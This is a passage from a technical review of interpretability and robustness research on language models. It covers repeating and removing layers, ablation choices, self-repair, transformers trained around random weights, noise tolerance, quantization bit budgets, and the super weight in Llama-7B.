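which overshoots if the second pass adds much the same as the first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, avoid the overshoot by taking two half-sized steps. If the stream has the value 10 in some direction and the block adds 1, one pass gives 11, two full passes give 12, and two half-steps give 11 again. They report that full-strength repeats nearly always lowered scores. With half-steps, the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on 16 tasks changed as follows:

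| Layers repeated | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

The gains are small enough to be partly luck in choosing the block, but the loss from repeating every layer is too large for that. Even half-steps seriously harm performance when the block includes the first and last layers.

Other studies found middle blocks that tolerate a second pass at full strength. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, searched Qwen3-8B for a good block to repeat and reran nine of the model's 36 layers. Its score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, but neither change was statistically significant.

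Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of repeating and skipping layers in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They did both to every possible block of layers in Qwen3-8B and tested the model on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The score collapsed whether they repeated or skipped a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised the score, although skipping layers in that part of the model lowered it. Skipping layers beyond layer 25 made little difference.

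*LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), a blog post by Ng, reports a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-27B, where repeating blocks near either end of the model harmed performance. Running layer 33 one extra time raised the model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.09 on 139 questions about emotions and by 0.02 on 120 arithmetic problems. Ng tested nearly 400 arrangements on these questions, so some of the gain may be luck.

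Some researchers search for the best arrangement of layers for each question. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) found shorter sequences of layers that still gave the right answer to over 75% of the questions a model had answered correctly, and sequences that gave the right answer to over 60% of those it had got wrong.

The result for wrong answers is weaker than it looks, because the search selects arrangements by checking them against the correct answer. On a question with four options, ten arrangements guessing independently at random would produce at least one correct answer 94% of the time. Westerhoff and colleagues repeated this kind of search and found that the arrangements for MMLU-Pro were fitted to the position of the correct option rather than its content. Undoing a single change in a successful arrangement usually brought the wrong answer back.

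### What missing layers cost in mathematics and code

Much of the evidence that middle layers are expendable comes from multiple-choice tests or single next-token predictions. Removing layers hurts performance far more when the model has to write out a solution.

Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the shortened models on answers written by the intact ones. With the best recipe, Llama 3.1 8B kept 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required writing. It kept 76% of its score on GSM8K, 63% and 39% on two programming tests, and 75% on summarization.

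Without retraining, the models lost almost all their ability to solve math problems. Removing 8 of Llama's 32 layers lowered its GSM8K score from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining weights on about 54,000 solutions to GSM8K training problems raised it to 51.5% at best. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral 7B, which originally scored 46.1%, recovered to only 11.3%.

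To test whether the shortened models fail because they loop or ramble and never reach an answer, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three models and measured 4-gram repetition and Self-BLEU. This explained some failures. Removing layer 2 of Qwen, for example, increased repetition and ruined its scores. But the sharpest drops in mathematics and programming scores in Qwen and Llama mostly occurred when removing a layer left the prose largely intact. Removing layer 24 of Mistral sharply increased repetition but did not lower its scores.

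They then gave the models problems that can be answered in one token, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" A model can't loop before its first token, yet removing layers near the middle of Llama still lowered its accuracy substantially. With a quarter of the layers gone, the average accuracy of three models was 29%. Retraining raised Llama's accuracy to 50%, compared with 60% for the intact model.

Written solutions contained the same kind of error. One shortened model correctly worked out that a man had 32 chickens, each laying 6 eggs a day, and then gave 32 × 6 as 364. In code, removing layer 23 of Qwen greatly increased the number of unmatched brackets, as in `arr[n - 1 - i)`.

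Summarization mostly held up when a single layer was missing, but not always when a quarter of the layers were. Mistral kept less than 11% of its summarization score under every retraining recipe, although it kept most of its multiple-choice performance.

### Deleted information and misleading information

Later layers are trained to use the output of earlier ones, so replacing a layer's output with zeros can itself disrupt their computation. The drop in performance after removing a layer therefore doesn't measure how much useful information that layer provided.

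Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two effects. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the current input. *Spoofing* is the harm from a replacement value that makes later layers behave as if the input were different, or that conflicts with everything else in the stream. They compare four replacements for the output of an attention head or MLP:

- *Zero ablation* uses zeros.
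- *Mean ablation* uses the average output over many inputs.
- *Resample ablation* uses the output for another, randomly chosen input.
- *Optimal ablation* uses the constant vector that gives the lowest loss, which they find by gradient descent.

A simple calculation shows why the choice matters. Split the trained output t into its average m and a part d that varies with the input and averages zero. Let M be the squared length of m and D the average squared length of d. The expected squared errors in the stream are:

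| Replacement for t | Squared error | Example with M = 3, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | D | 1 |
| Output for another input | 2D | 2 |
| Zero | M + D | 4 |
| Random vector as long as t | 2(M + D) | 8 |

None of the first three replacements depends on the current input, so they all delete the same information, but their errors differ by a factor of four. A random vector also deletes that information, and in this example its error is eight times that of the mean.

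Squared error is only a rough guide to loss, so the best constant can give a lower average loss than the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. This includes a random replacement, since each random draw is itself a constant.

Li and Janson measured these effects in GPT-2 small by having it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Any loss beyond that from the best constant is due to spoofing, so about 89% of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from misleading values rather than lost information. This is one narrow task in a small model, and the proportions could differ for whole layers.

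This suggests that a collapse in the noise experiments greatly overstates how much information a layer provided. The argument applies fully when an experimenter replaces a layer's output with random vectors unrelated to the input, but only approximately to random weights, whose output still depends on the input. Heap and colleagues found that random layers preserve information about which token they received. But the later layers were not trained to read this scrambled information, so most of it probably acts as spoofing. Additive noise may delete very little of the layer's information.

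An experiment could measure the two effects separately in the same model. It would first replace a layer's output with the best constant, then undo that change and give the layer random weights. The increase in loss from the first change would estimate the effect of removing the layer's information, and the difference between the two increases would estimate the harm done by the random output.

### How later layers compensate for a loss

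Removing part of a model can also do less damage than expected, because later parts change their output to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models by replacing the outputs of single attention heads with their outputs on unrelated text.

The experiment compared an attention head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token, with its total effect, which is how much that score falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head directly contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

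This self-repair appeared in many of the later layers of every model, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was so large that the correct token's score rose after the head was replaced. When heads in early layers were replaced, later layers often made the loss worse instead.

Two mechanisms explain part of the repair. In one, neurons normally cancel some of what an earlier head adds. If a head adds 1 to the correct token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons produced much of this effect, and that these neurons differed between prompts.

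The other mechanism is normalization. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the final normalization step enlarges everything that remains. Let S and S′ be the lengths of the final stream before and after the change, u the original score of the correct token, and Δe the change in the head's direct effect. If nothing but normalization follows the head, the score changes by

Δu = (S/S′ − 1)u + (S/S′)Δe

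Suppose u is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score loses 0.51 from the second term and gains 0.30 from the first, a net loss of 0.21. The 2% change in length therefore offsets more than half of the 0.51 loss. On average, normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda describe as rough.

Noise that lengthens the stream reverses this mechanism. If the noise is perpendicular to the stream and equally long, S/S′ is 0.71, as calculated earlier. With the same u and the same lost contribution, the score falls by about 4.7. All the other token scores shrink too, as if the temperature had risen to 1.41.

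It is unclear whether models learn to repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda consider the normalization effect a by-product of the mathematics. They also suggest that the stream may hold a provisional prediction, and that each layer corrects the errors that remain in it. A later layer could then make a correction that a missing layer would have made, as long as the error could still be detected from the stream. This would help explain why middle layers are easier to skip than early ones.

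### When averaging does more harm than noise

Wietrzykowski's results on SmolLM2-135M don't support ranking noise as the harshest of these interventions. He replaced layers with the average of their two neighbours, and he also added Gaussian noise to 13 layers, one at a time, with a standard deviation half that of each layer's weights. The averaging column below gives perplexities calculated from his percentage increases and his stated baseline of 22.6.

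| Layer | Perplexity after averaging | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 641 | 54.7 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 564 | 58.4 |
| 10 | 2,253 | 58.7 |
| 11 | 14,355 | 4,323 |
| 17 | 22.5 | 18.5 |
| 24 | 48.6 | 26.8 |

In layer 8, averaging did about ten times as much damage as additive noise, probably because averaging discards the layer's own weights. Additive noise keeps them, and at this noise level the noisy weights still have a correlation of 0.89 with the trained ones. The average of two neighbouring layers may have almost no correlation with the layer it replaces, because the hidden units of different layers have no common order. If so, averaging is more like replacing the weights with noise than like a gentle blend.

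The paper's own measurements partly support this. Wietrzykowski reports a correlation of −0.50 between the change in weights from one layer to the next and the following change, which he interprets as an oscillation. But if the weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ of successive layers are independent with the same variance, the correlation is also exactly −0.50, because the changes W₂ − W₁ and W₃ − W₂ share only W₂, with opposite signs. Adding the same fixed matrix to every layer would leave this correlation unchanged, so the result doesn't prove that the layers are unrelated. A regression in the paper predicts the gate weights well from earlier layers but fails for the V and O matrices, so averaging should ruin at least V and O.

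Zeroing was far worse than either. Setting the weights of nine supposedly redundant layers to zero raised perplexity to 15.5 million, over 300 times that of a uniform guess. A layer with zero weights adds nothing to the stream, so zeroing it has the same effect as skipping it. But the nine layers included the first and the last, so the result doesn't show what happens when only middle layers are missing, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models tolerate skipped layers. The paper counted the first and last layers as redundant because its results gave them a damage score of zero, although the averaging test needs a neighbour on each side and could not apply to them. Noise in the last layer alone raised perplexity to 1,289, which shows that this layer was not redundant.

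The baseline is also uncertain. The abstract gives a 49% increase in perplexity for multiplying the nine layers' weights by 0.9, but the results table gives 19%. Most of the other percentages in that table imply a baseline of about 18.1 instead of 22.6, which would make the increase 49%.

The choice of baseline matters for the paper's most surprising claim, that layers 14 and 17 are "anti-layers" that make the model worse. The claim rests partly on their perplexities after noise, 19.4 and 18.5, which are better than the baseline of 22.6 but slightly worse than the baseline of 18.1. If 18.1 is correct, noise made the model worse in all 13 layers. Averaging would still do far more harm than noise in layers 1, 8, 10 and 11, because the gap between the two there is much too large for the choice of baseline to explain.

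The results come from one small model and ten test sentences, so they provide little evidence about language models in general. They do show that an intervention without random numbers can do more harm than noise when it removes more of the trained weights, and that moderate noise in a single middle layer, here layer 11, can ruin a small model.

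## Experiments that train a model around random weights

Replacing a layer of a trained model with random weights leaves the neighbouring layers fitted to the original. If the model then fails, the random weights may be useless in themselves or only mismatched with the weights around them. Researchers can investigate this by training the neighbouring layers with the random weights in place. Image classifiers with frozen random blocks performed fairly well when trained this way.

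A simple case shows what such training can do. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by a trained matrix W and then by a second matrix U, so its output is UWx. Replacing W with a random matrix R gives URx, which is unrelated to the right answer. But a random square matrix almost always has an inverse, R⁻¹, so training could change the second matrix to U′ = UWR⁻¹. Then

U′Rx = UWR⁻¹Rx = UWx

and the original output is back, although R is still random. The random matrix passed on all the information in x. But U′ contains W, so the neighbour had to relearn what the lost matrix did. Good results after retraining therefore show that random weights needn't get in the way. They don't show that nothing was lost.

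### Training only the embeddings

Real layers contain attention and nonlinear functions, which an adjacent matrix can't simply undo. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas froze all the inner layers at their initial random values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding, the matrix that produces the token scores. In the smallest case, they trained about 90,000 weights around 25 million random ones.

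The four tasks were adding two numbers modulo 199, finding the value paired with a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs ("needle in a haystack"), adding ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether parentheses balance. The table gives median test accuracy in percent over ten runs of two-layer models. Width is the length of each token's vector.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Random layers, width 1,024, only unembedding trained |
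|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100 | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 0.4 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100 | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Decimal addition | 100 | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 | 27.3 |
| Parentheses | 100 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100 | 92.3 |

The last column shows that training a new output layer on top of the random layers isn't enough, and that the input embeddings also have to change. Zhong and Andreas attribute the wide models' success to "subspace selection", in which the embeddings place the tokens in the few directions where the random layers already compute something suitable. A wide layer offers more directions to choose from.

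If this explanation is right, random layers should fail at computations that need many directions at once. One experiment tested this by training the embeddings of a random transformer to reproduce the outputs of another, smaller transformer. The error rose sharply as the smaller transformer's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

Memorization was also poor with random inner layers. Given 262,144 arbitrary associations between numbers, a fully trained model of width 128 learned 80.5% and one with random inner layers learned 4.5%. The second model had fewer weights to train, but it also stored only 0.4 bits in each of them, compared with 2.9 in the fully trained model.

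On a collection of simple children's stories, the best random model had a perplexity of 14, compared with 3.9 for a fully trained one. This random model had a width of 512, and a fully trained model with a width of 32 did about as well. Two random layers gave a lower loss than four. The random model's continuation of a story about a boy with toy blocks stayed on the subject and was mostly grammatical, but it made little sense ("Max wanted to keep himself. He had to be so much fun"), and nearly every sentence began with "Max".

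### Freezing part of each layer

Random weights do less harm in some parts of a layer than in others. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models from scratch with the query and key matrices frozen at random values. In another version, they replaced attention with a fixed random mixing pattern that ignored the content of the text. The table shows their losses converted to perplexity.

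| Model | Wikipedia | Educational web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| Random Q and K | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Fixed random mixing | 41.7 | 59.1 |

Random Q and K can work because the attention score between two tokens depends on their vectors as well as on the matrices. For vectors h₁ and h₂, the score is proportional to (W_Q h₁)·(W_K h₂). Even with both matrices fixed, the rest of the model can still learn to produce vectors that get high scores when one token should attend to the other. The fixed mixing pattern doesn't allow this. On a haystack task, the model with random Q and K found the right value 97% of the time, while the model with fixed mixing found it 11% of the time.

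Freezing the MLPs at random values harmed memorization more than freezing Q and K. In a small model, Dong, Noci and colleagues found that accuracy on arbitrary associations was 100% with full training, 69% with random Q and K, and 19% with random MLPs. The model with random MLPs had only about half as many trainable weights as the one with random Q and K, but it also stored half as much in each trainable weight.

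Layers trained on text can be much better than random ones even for tasks unrelated to text. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B with six frozen random layers of the same width, training only the parts around them. On a copying task, the random layers scored 0.28 and 0.31 with two seeds, and the Gemma layers scored 0.18 (lower is better). On addition, the random layers scored 0.38 and the Gemma layers 0.21. On predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change by a fixed rule, the training loss with random layers stayed at 0.693, the loss from guessing each cell by coin toss. But the random weights had GPT-2's initial scale, not the scale of Gemma's trained weights, which may explain part of the gap.

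### Keeping some random weights and deleting the rest

A random network can also become useful without any change to the values of the weights it keeps. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, gave every random weight in a translation model an importance score. They kept the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero:

W_used = W ⊙ M, where M is 1 for the top k% of scores and 0 elsewhere

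The experiment reused a single random layer, with a different mask M each time. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations. All the random models keep half their weights.

| Model | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 34.66 | 27.51 |
| Random, including embeddings | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Random, with trained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
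| Random, with trained embeddings, twice as wide | 34.14 | 25.24 |

Choosing which random weights to keep is itself training, because the importance scores come from gradient descent on translated sentences, just as ordinary weights do. The result therefore doesn't show that random weights can translate on their own. For example, suppose a connection works best with a strength of 0.1 and the model has four random weights in parallel: 0.3, −0.2, 0.7 and −0.5. Keeping only the first two gives 0.1.

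The mask can also hold a lot of information, because there are nearly 2ⁿ ways to keep half of n weights. With a million weights, a mask that keeps half of them can store about a million bits, one that keeps 90% can store about 470,000, and one that keeps them all stores none. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues got the best translations when they kept half the weights and the worst when they kept nearly all or nearly none. One random layer with several masks also did about as well as six separate random layers, which suggests that the particular random numbers hardly matter.

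### Scrambling trained weights and training again

The reverse test starts with trained weights, scrambles them, and continues training. If trained weights are useful only because of their arrangement, scrambled weights should be no better a starting point than fresh random ones.

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, did this with small transformers, most of them with two layers and a width of 16. They pre-trained the models on procedural data, which are sequences that a simple program generates, such as nested brackets. They then shuffled the weights within each layer or added Gaussian noise, and fine-tuned the models on other tasks. Their scale runs from 0, for a random start, to 1, for intact pre-trained weights:

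score = (accuracy with scrambled weights − accuracy from random start) / (accuracy with intact weights − accuracy from random start)

On the haystack task, accuracy was 11.3% from a random start, 98.9% with intact weights and 17.2% with shuffled ones. Shuffled weights therefore gained 5.9 points over a random start, compared with 87.6 for intact weights, which gives a score of 5.9/87.6, or 0.07. The table applies the formula to the average accuracies.

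| Task | Random start | Intact | Shuffled | Noise, σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 11.3% | 98.9% | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Addition | 59.1% | 87.8% | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Reversed addition | 76.4% | 90.1% | 0.47 | −0.18 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Sorting | 82.7% | 98.7% | 0.72 | 0.83 | −0.68 | −2.80 |
| Next word in stories | 40.2% | 41.6% | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

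Shuffling removed nearly all the benefit in the haystack and addition tasks. More than half of it remained in sorting and next-word prediction, so the distribution of weight sizes must help by itself. The next-word result means little in practice, though, because the total benefit was only 1.4 percentage points.

Scores below zero mean that the model did worse than it did from a random start. With the strongest noise, sorting accuracy was 37.9%. One likely reason is the scale of the noise, since σ = 0.10 is five times the usual initial standard deviation for GPT-2-style models like these.

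Shinnick and colleagues state that performance fell consistently as they increased the noise, but reversed addition is an exception. Its scores fluctuate because most have a standard deviation of 16 to 24 points across runs, which is larger than the 13.7-point gain from pre-training.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports the same scrambling results for the first four tasks and adds other controls. Shuffling the tokens in the pre-training sequences, instead of the weights, removed the whole benefit on the haystack task. Procedural pre-training also produced some attention heads that focused on very few tokens. Transferring only the three most focused heads kept the benefit, but forcing three heads in an untrained model to be equally focused didn't reproduce it. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights also gained from procedural pre-training, but the scrambling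 tests cover only the small models.

Intact trained weights can be a worse starting point than random ones. After pre-training on copying, a model that kept all its weights reached 18.8% on the haystack task, while one that kept only the attention weights, with random MLPs and embeddings, reached 99.0%. The comparison isn't clean, because the first model's token embeddings all started as the same average vector, which may have slowed its learning. Still, trained weights can evidently suit a new task badly, and fine-tuning may not fix this. Parts from different models can also work together after fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues combined attention weights from one model with MLPs from another and got an average accuracy of 89.3% on four tasks, compared with 57.4% when starting from random weights.

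Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, had done similar tests on image classifiers. They took the weights from 500 or 2,000 steps into training, kept only a subset chosen by pruning, and scrambled those before training further. Weights shuffled within their layers did no better than the original random ones, so the useful arrangement had formed within 500 steps. Unlike in the sorting task, the distribution of sizes gave no advantage without that arrangement.

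At 500 steps, the networks tolerated added noise of half to one times the initial standard deviation, and at 2,000 steps they did reasonably well even at twice that level. Across all the ways of scrambling that Frankle and colleagues tried, larger changes went with lower accuracy later. The correlation was about −0.7, so the size of the change accounted for roughly half the variation in accuracy.

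### Readable features in random models

Interpretability tools can also find seemingly meaningful features in random layers. Heap and colleagues scored the features that sparse autoencoders found in trained and randomized Pythia models. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. Features from the trained and randomized versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, scored similarly. When each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, the scores fell nearly to chance.

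The readable structure may come from the text. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of property values, nearly all zero, and D gives each property a direction. A random matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can still find z. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make vectors look sparser than their inputs, and they leave open which effect matters more.

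The problem lies partly in the scores, which can be high even when an autoencoder is partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When used to edit the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four standard designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variance.

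*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several methods besides autoencoders that can give plausible explanations of random networks, including probes and causal analyses. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Even a real mechanism needn't depend on trained inner weights. In one of Zhong and Andreas's random models, one attention head linked each value to its marker and another used this link to find the answer, much as heads in fully trained models do.

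A readable feature in a layer is therefore weak evidence that training built something there. Better evidence would be a property that a randomized copy of the model lacks, such as the broader features in the later layers of trained Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in the trained model than in a random one.

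### How much of a collapse is mismatch

In a model with a residual stream, some of the harm from a random layer is certainly mismatch whenever skipping the layer does less harm. Suppose one multiplies the random layer's output by a single trainable number g:

y = x + g · Layer(x)

The model has the full damage at g = 1 and skips the layer at g = 0. Training g could therefore remove at least the difference in damage between these two settings, and a single number can't store anything about language. Optimal ablation suggests that the mismatch is even larger than this difference, because skipping a component also gives later layers partly misleading input.

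If every layer is random, setting g to 0 in all of them leaves only the embedding and the unembedding. If retrained, these could learn which tokens tend to follow the current one. The model should then do no worse than a uniform guess, but it would not regain any ability that depends on earlier tokens.

The children's stories give a rough idea of how much random layers could add. Training only the embeddings and unembedding around random layers lowered perplexity from 10,000, the level of a uniform guess, to 14. Full training lowered it to 3.9, so the model with random layers achieved 84% of the improvement in loss. This figure overstates how much of a collapse is due to mismatch with the random layers, because the embeddings also learned from the stories, and much of the gain probably came from simple word frequencies. The share should also be lower for text that requires more knowledge,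 since models with random inner layers memorized so little.

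## How precisely the weights must be set, and which matter most

If a model still works with noise added to all its weights, those weights didn't have to be exact. The amount of noise it tolerates gives an estimate of how many bits are needed to store each weight.

### From tolerated noise to bits per weight

Suppose a model's weights have a standard deviation of s, and noise with standard deviation σ does no harm. Values much closer together than σ are then interchangeable. That leaves roughly s/σ distinguishable values for each weight, and specifying one of them takes

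bits per weight ≈ log₂(s/σ)

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, gave a more careful version of this argument. They imagined a sender who transmits a trained network to a receiver:

1. Both agree in advance on a bell curve with standard deviation s that describes the weights in general.
2. For each weight, the sender uses random bits to pick a value from a narrower bell curve, centred on the trained value w and with standard deviation σ. The sender transmits this value very precisely, which takes many bits.
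3. The receiver also gets the corrections needed to reconstruct the correct training outputs. By repeating the training, the receiver can work out the narrow curve and then recover the random bits that the sender used. Those bits were delivered too, so they count as a refund.

The net cost of one weight, in bits, is

log₂(s/σ) + (σ² − s² + w²)/(2s² ln 2)

Since w² averages s², the second term nearly vanishes on average when σ is much smaller than s.

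Assuming s = 0.02, noise of σ = 0.005, at which Qwen2.5 7B lost half its coding score, corresponds to 2 bits per weight. Noise of σ = 0.0015, at which its mathematics and general knowledge scores held steady, corresponds to 3.7 bits. With s = 0.014, as in the Llama gate matrix, both figures fall by half a bit. Developers usually release weights in 16 bits, so most of that precision appears unnecessary.

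### Storing weights in few bits

Quantization tests this directly by rounding the weights to a small set of values, four for 2 bits or sixteen for 4 bits. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, compared several quantization methods on Llama 2 7B. These are perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Method | 16 bits | About 4 bits | About 3 bits | About 2 bits |
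|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTIP | 5.12 | 5.17 | 5.38 | 6.82 |
| QuIP# | 5.12 | 5.22 | 5.60 | 8.22 |
| GPTQ with HIGGS | 5.12 | 5.21 | 5.56 | 8.64 |

The damage becomes serious between 3 and 2 bits per weight, within the range of the estimate. Test scores start to fall at slightly higher precision. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.4% on MMLU with 16-bit weights, 63.9% with 4 bits and 61.6% with 3.25 bits.

The agreement is partly luck, because rounding error differs from random noise. For normally distributed weights, the information-theoretic minimum error is s/2ᴿ with R bits per weight, or 25% of s with 2 bits. Rounding each weight separately to the best four values gives an error of 34% of s, so simple rounding needs about half a bit more per weight than the formula predicts.

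Rounding error also depends on the weight being rounded. Zhelnin, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) point out in *GIFT-SW* that the error can be treated as independent random noise only under conditions that often fail in practice.

A good rounding method can choose errors that cancel. Suppose two weights are both 0.4, their inputs are always equal, and only whole numbers are allowed. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gives 0 and 0, so their sum is 0 instead of 0.8. Rounding one of them up gives a sum of 1, which is much closer, although the weights have moved further in total. GPTQ, a widely used method, uses sample text to adjust weights in a similar way. Random noise isn't chosen to cancel, so a model may work with fewer bits than its noise tolerance implies.

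### How weight error adds up to perplexity

The formula log₂(s/σ) also treats every matrix as equally sensitive. Malinovskii and colleagues' "linearity theorem" allows for differences between matrices. Let t be the relative error of a matrix:

t² = ‖new weights − trained weights‖² / ‖trained weights‖²

For additive noise, t is simply σ/s. If all the errors are small, then on average

new perplexity ≈ original perplexity + Σ αₗ tₗ²

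where αₗ is a constant that expresses how sensitive matrix l is. For example, two matrices with constants of 10 and 2 and a relative error of 10% each would raise perplexity by 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. The constants don't depend on the source of the error, so Malinovskii and colleagues could measure them by adding Gaussian noise to one matrix at a time, at 15 noise levels, and then use them to predict the effect of rounding.

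Removing one bit per weight roughly doubles t, so it should quadruple the rise in perplexity. In the table above, going from 4 to 3 bits multiplied the rise by 4.6 to 5.0, which is close, but going from 3 to 2 bits multiplied it by 6.4 to 8.0. Malinovskii and colleagues likewise found that their predictions for Llama 3.1 8B were accurate above about 3 bits and failed below that. Replacing a whole matrix with noise of matched size gives t = 1.41, about ten times the smallest possible error at 3 bits, so the theorem can't be used to predict the effect.

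The constants were useful for deciding how many bits to give each matrix. Rounding all of Llama 3.1 8B's matrices uniformly, at an average of 3.25 bits per weight, raised perplexity from 5.61 to 7.11. Giving more bits to the sensitive matrices while keeping the same average lowered it to 6.39, which removed nearly half of the increase.

The proof assumes that the loss curves about equally in every direction within a matrix. Malinovskii and colleagues checked this only for small selections of weights in a model with 125 million weights. The assumption can't be exactly true, since a few directions are far more harmful than the rest, but these differences mostly average out when errors are spread over millions of weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) adds that the theorem concerns errors in the weights. Methods such as GPTQ minimize errors in a matrix's output, which is equivalent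 to minimizing errors in the weights only if the inputs have no preferred direction. The example of the two weights of 0.4 shows how much weight error and output error can differ.

### The chance of finding a working model at random

A model can tolerate noise in every weight and still be practically impossible to find by chance. If each of 7 billion weights needs 2 bits, a random draw has a one in four chance of getting any given weight right and a one in 4^(7 billion) chance of getting them all right. 4^(7 billion) is a number with about 4.2 billion digits.

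Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that randomly drawn weights would be equivalent to the trained ones in Pythia 31M, which has 31 million weights. They counted weights as equivalent if the resulting token probabilities differed from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Starting from the trained weights, they moved in many random directions and searched in each for the distance r at which the divergence reached 0.01 nats. In n dimensions, the volume of the region of equivalent weights is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

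The result was a chance of about 1 in 10^(360 million) of drawing such a model from the distribution used to initialize it. That is about 39 bits per weight, ten times the estimate from noise tolerance. Several differences help explain the gap:

- The standard is stricter. The volume grew with the cutoff about as fast as constant curvature would predict. If this held up to a cutoff of 1 nat, it would save 3.3 bits per weight.
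- The draws come from the initial distribution instead of one fitted to the trained weights. By Hinton and van Camp's formula, a trained weight that lies five initial standard deviations from zero costs about 18 bits more than one at zero.
- The method tends to underestimate the volume. In 31 million dimensions, a region that extends 1% further has 10^134,000 times the volume, so rare long directions dominate the average and a limited sample misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by favouring directions in which the loss is flat, but they don't know how much of it remains.

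The 39 bits are therefore best treated as an upper limit. The trend during training is more informative than this number. The volume shrank as Pythia learned, so the trained model took more bits to specify. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on certain held-out images. Its volume was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier, which supports the idea that networks that generalize well occupy more of weight space.

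### One weight that a model can't do without

Individual weights differ enormously in importance, which these averages don't show. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a single weight in Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, whose removal ruins the model.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
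| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance. The super weight is in the MLP down matrix of layer 2 and multiplies an unusually large hidden value. The product is a very large number in one coordinate of the residual stream, and it persists through all later layers. Setting the super weight to zero shrinks this number by 75%.

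Yu and colleagues kept the super weight at zero but restored the enormous number, to test whether losing that number explains the damage. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That share may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places. The match looks like a copying error, since perplexity is still above 700.

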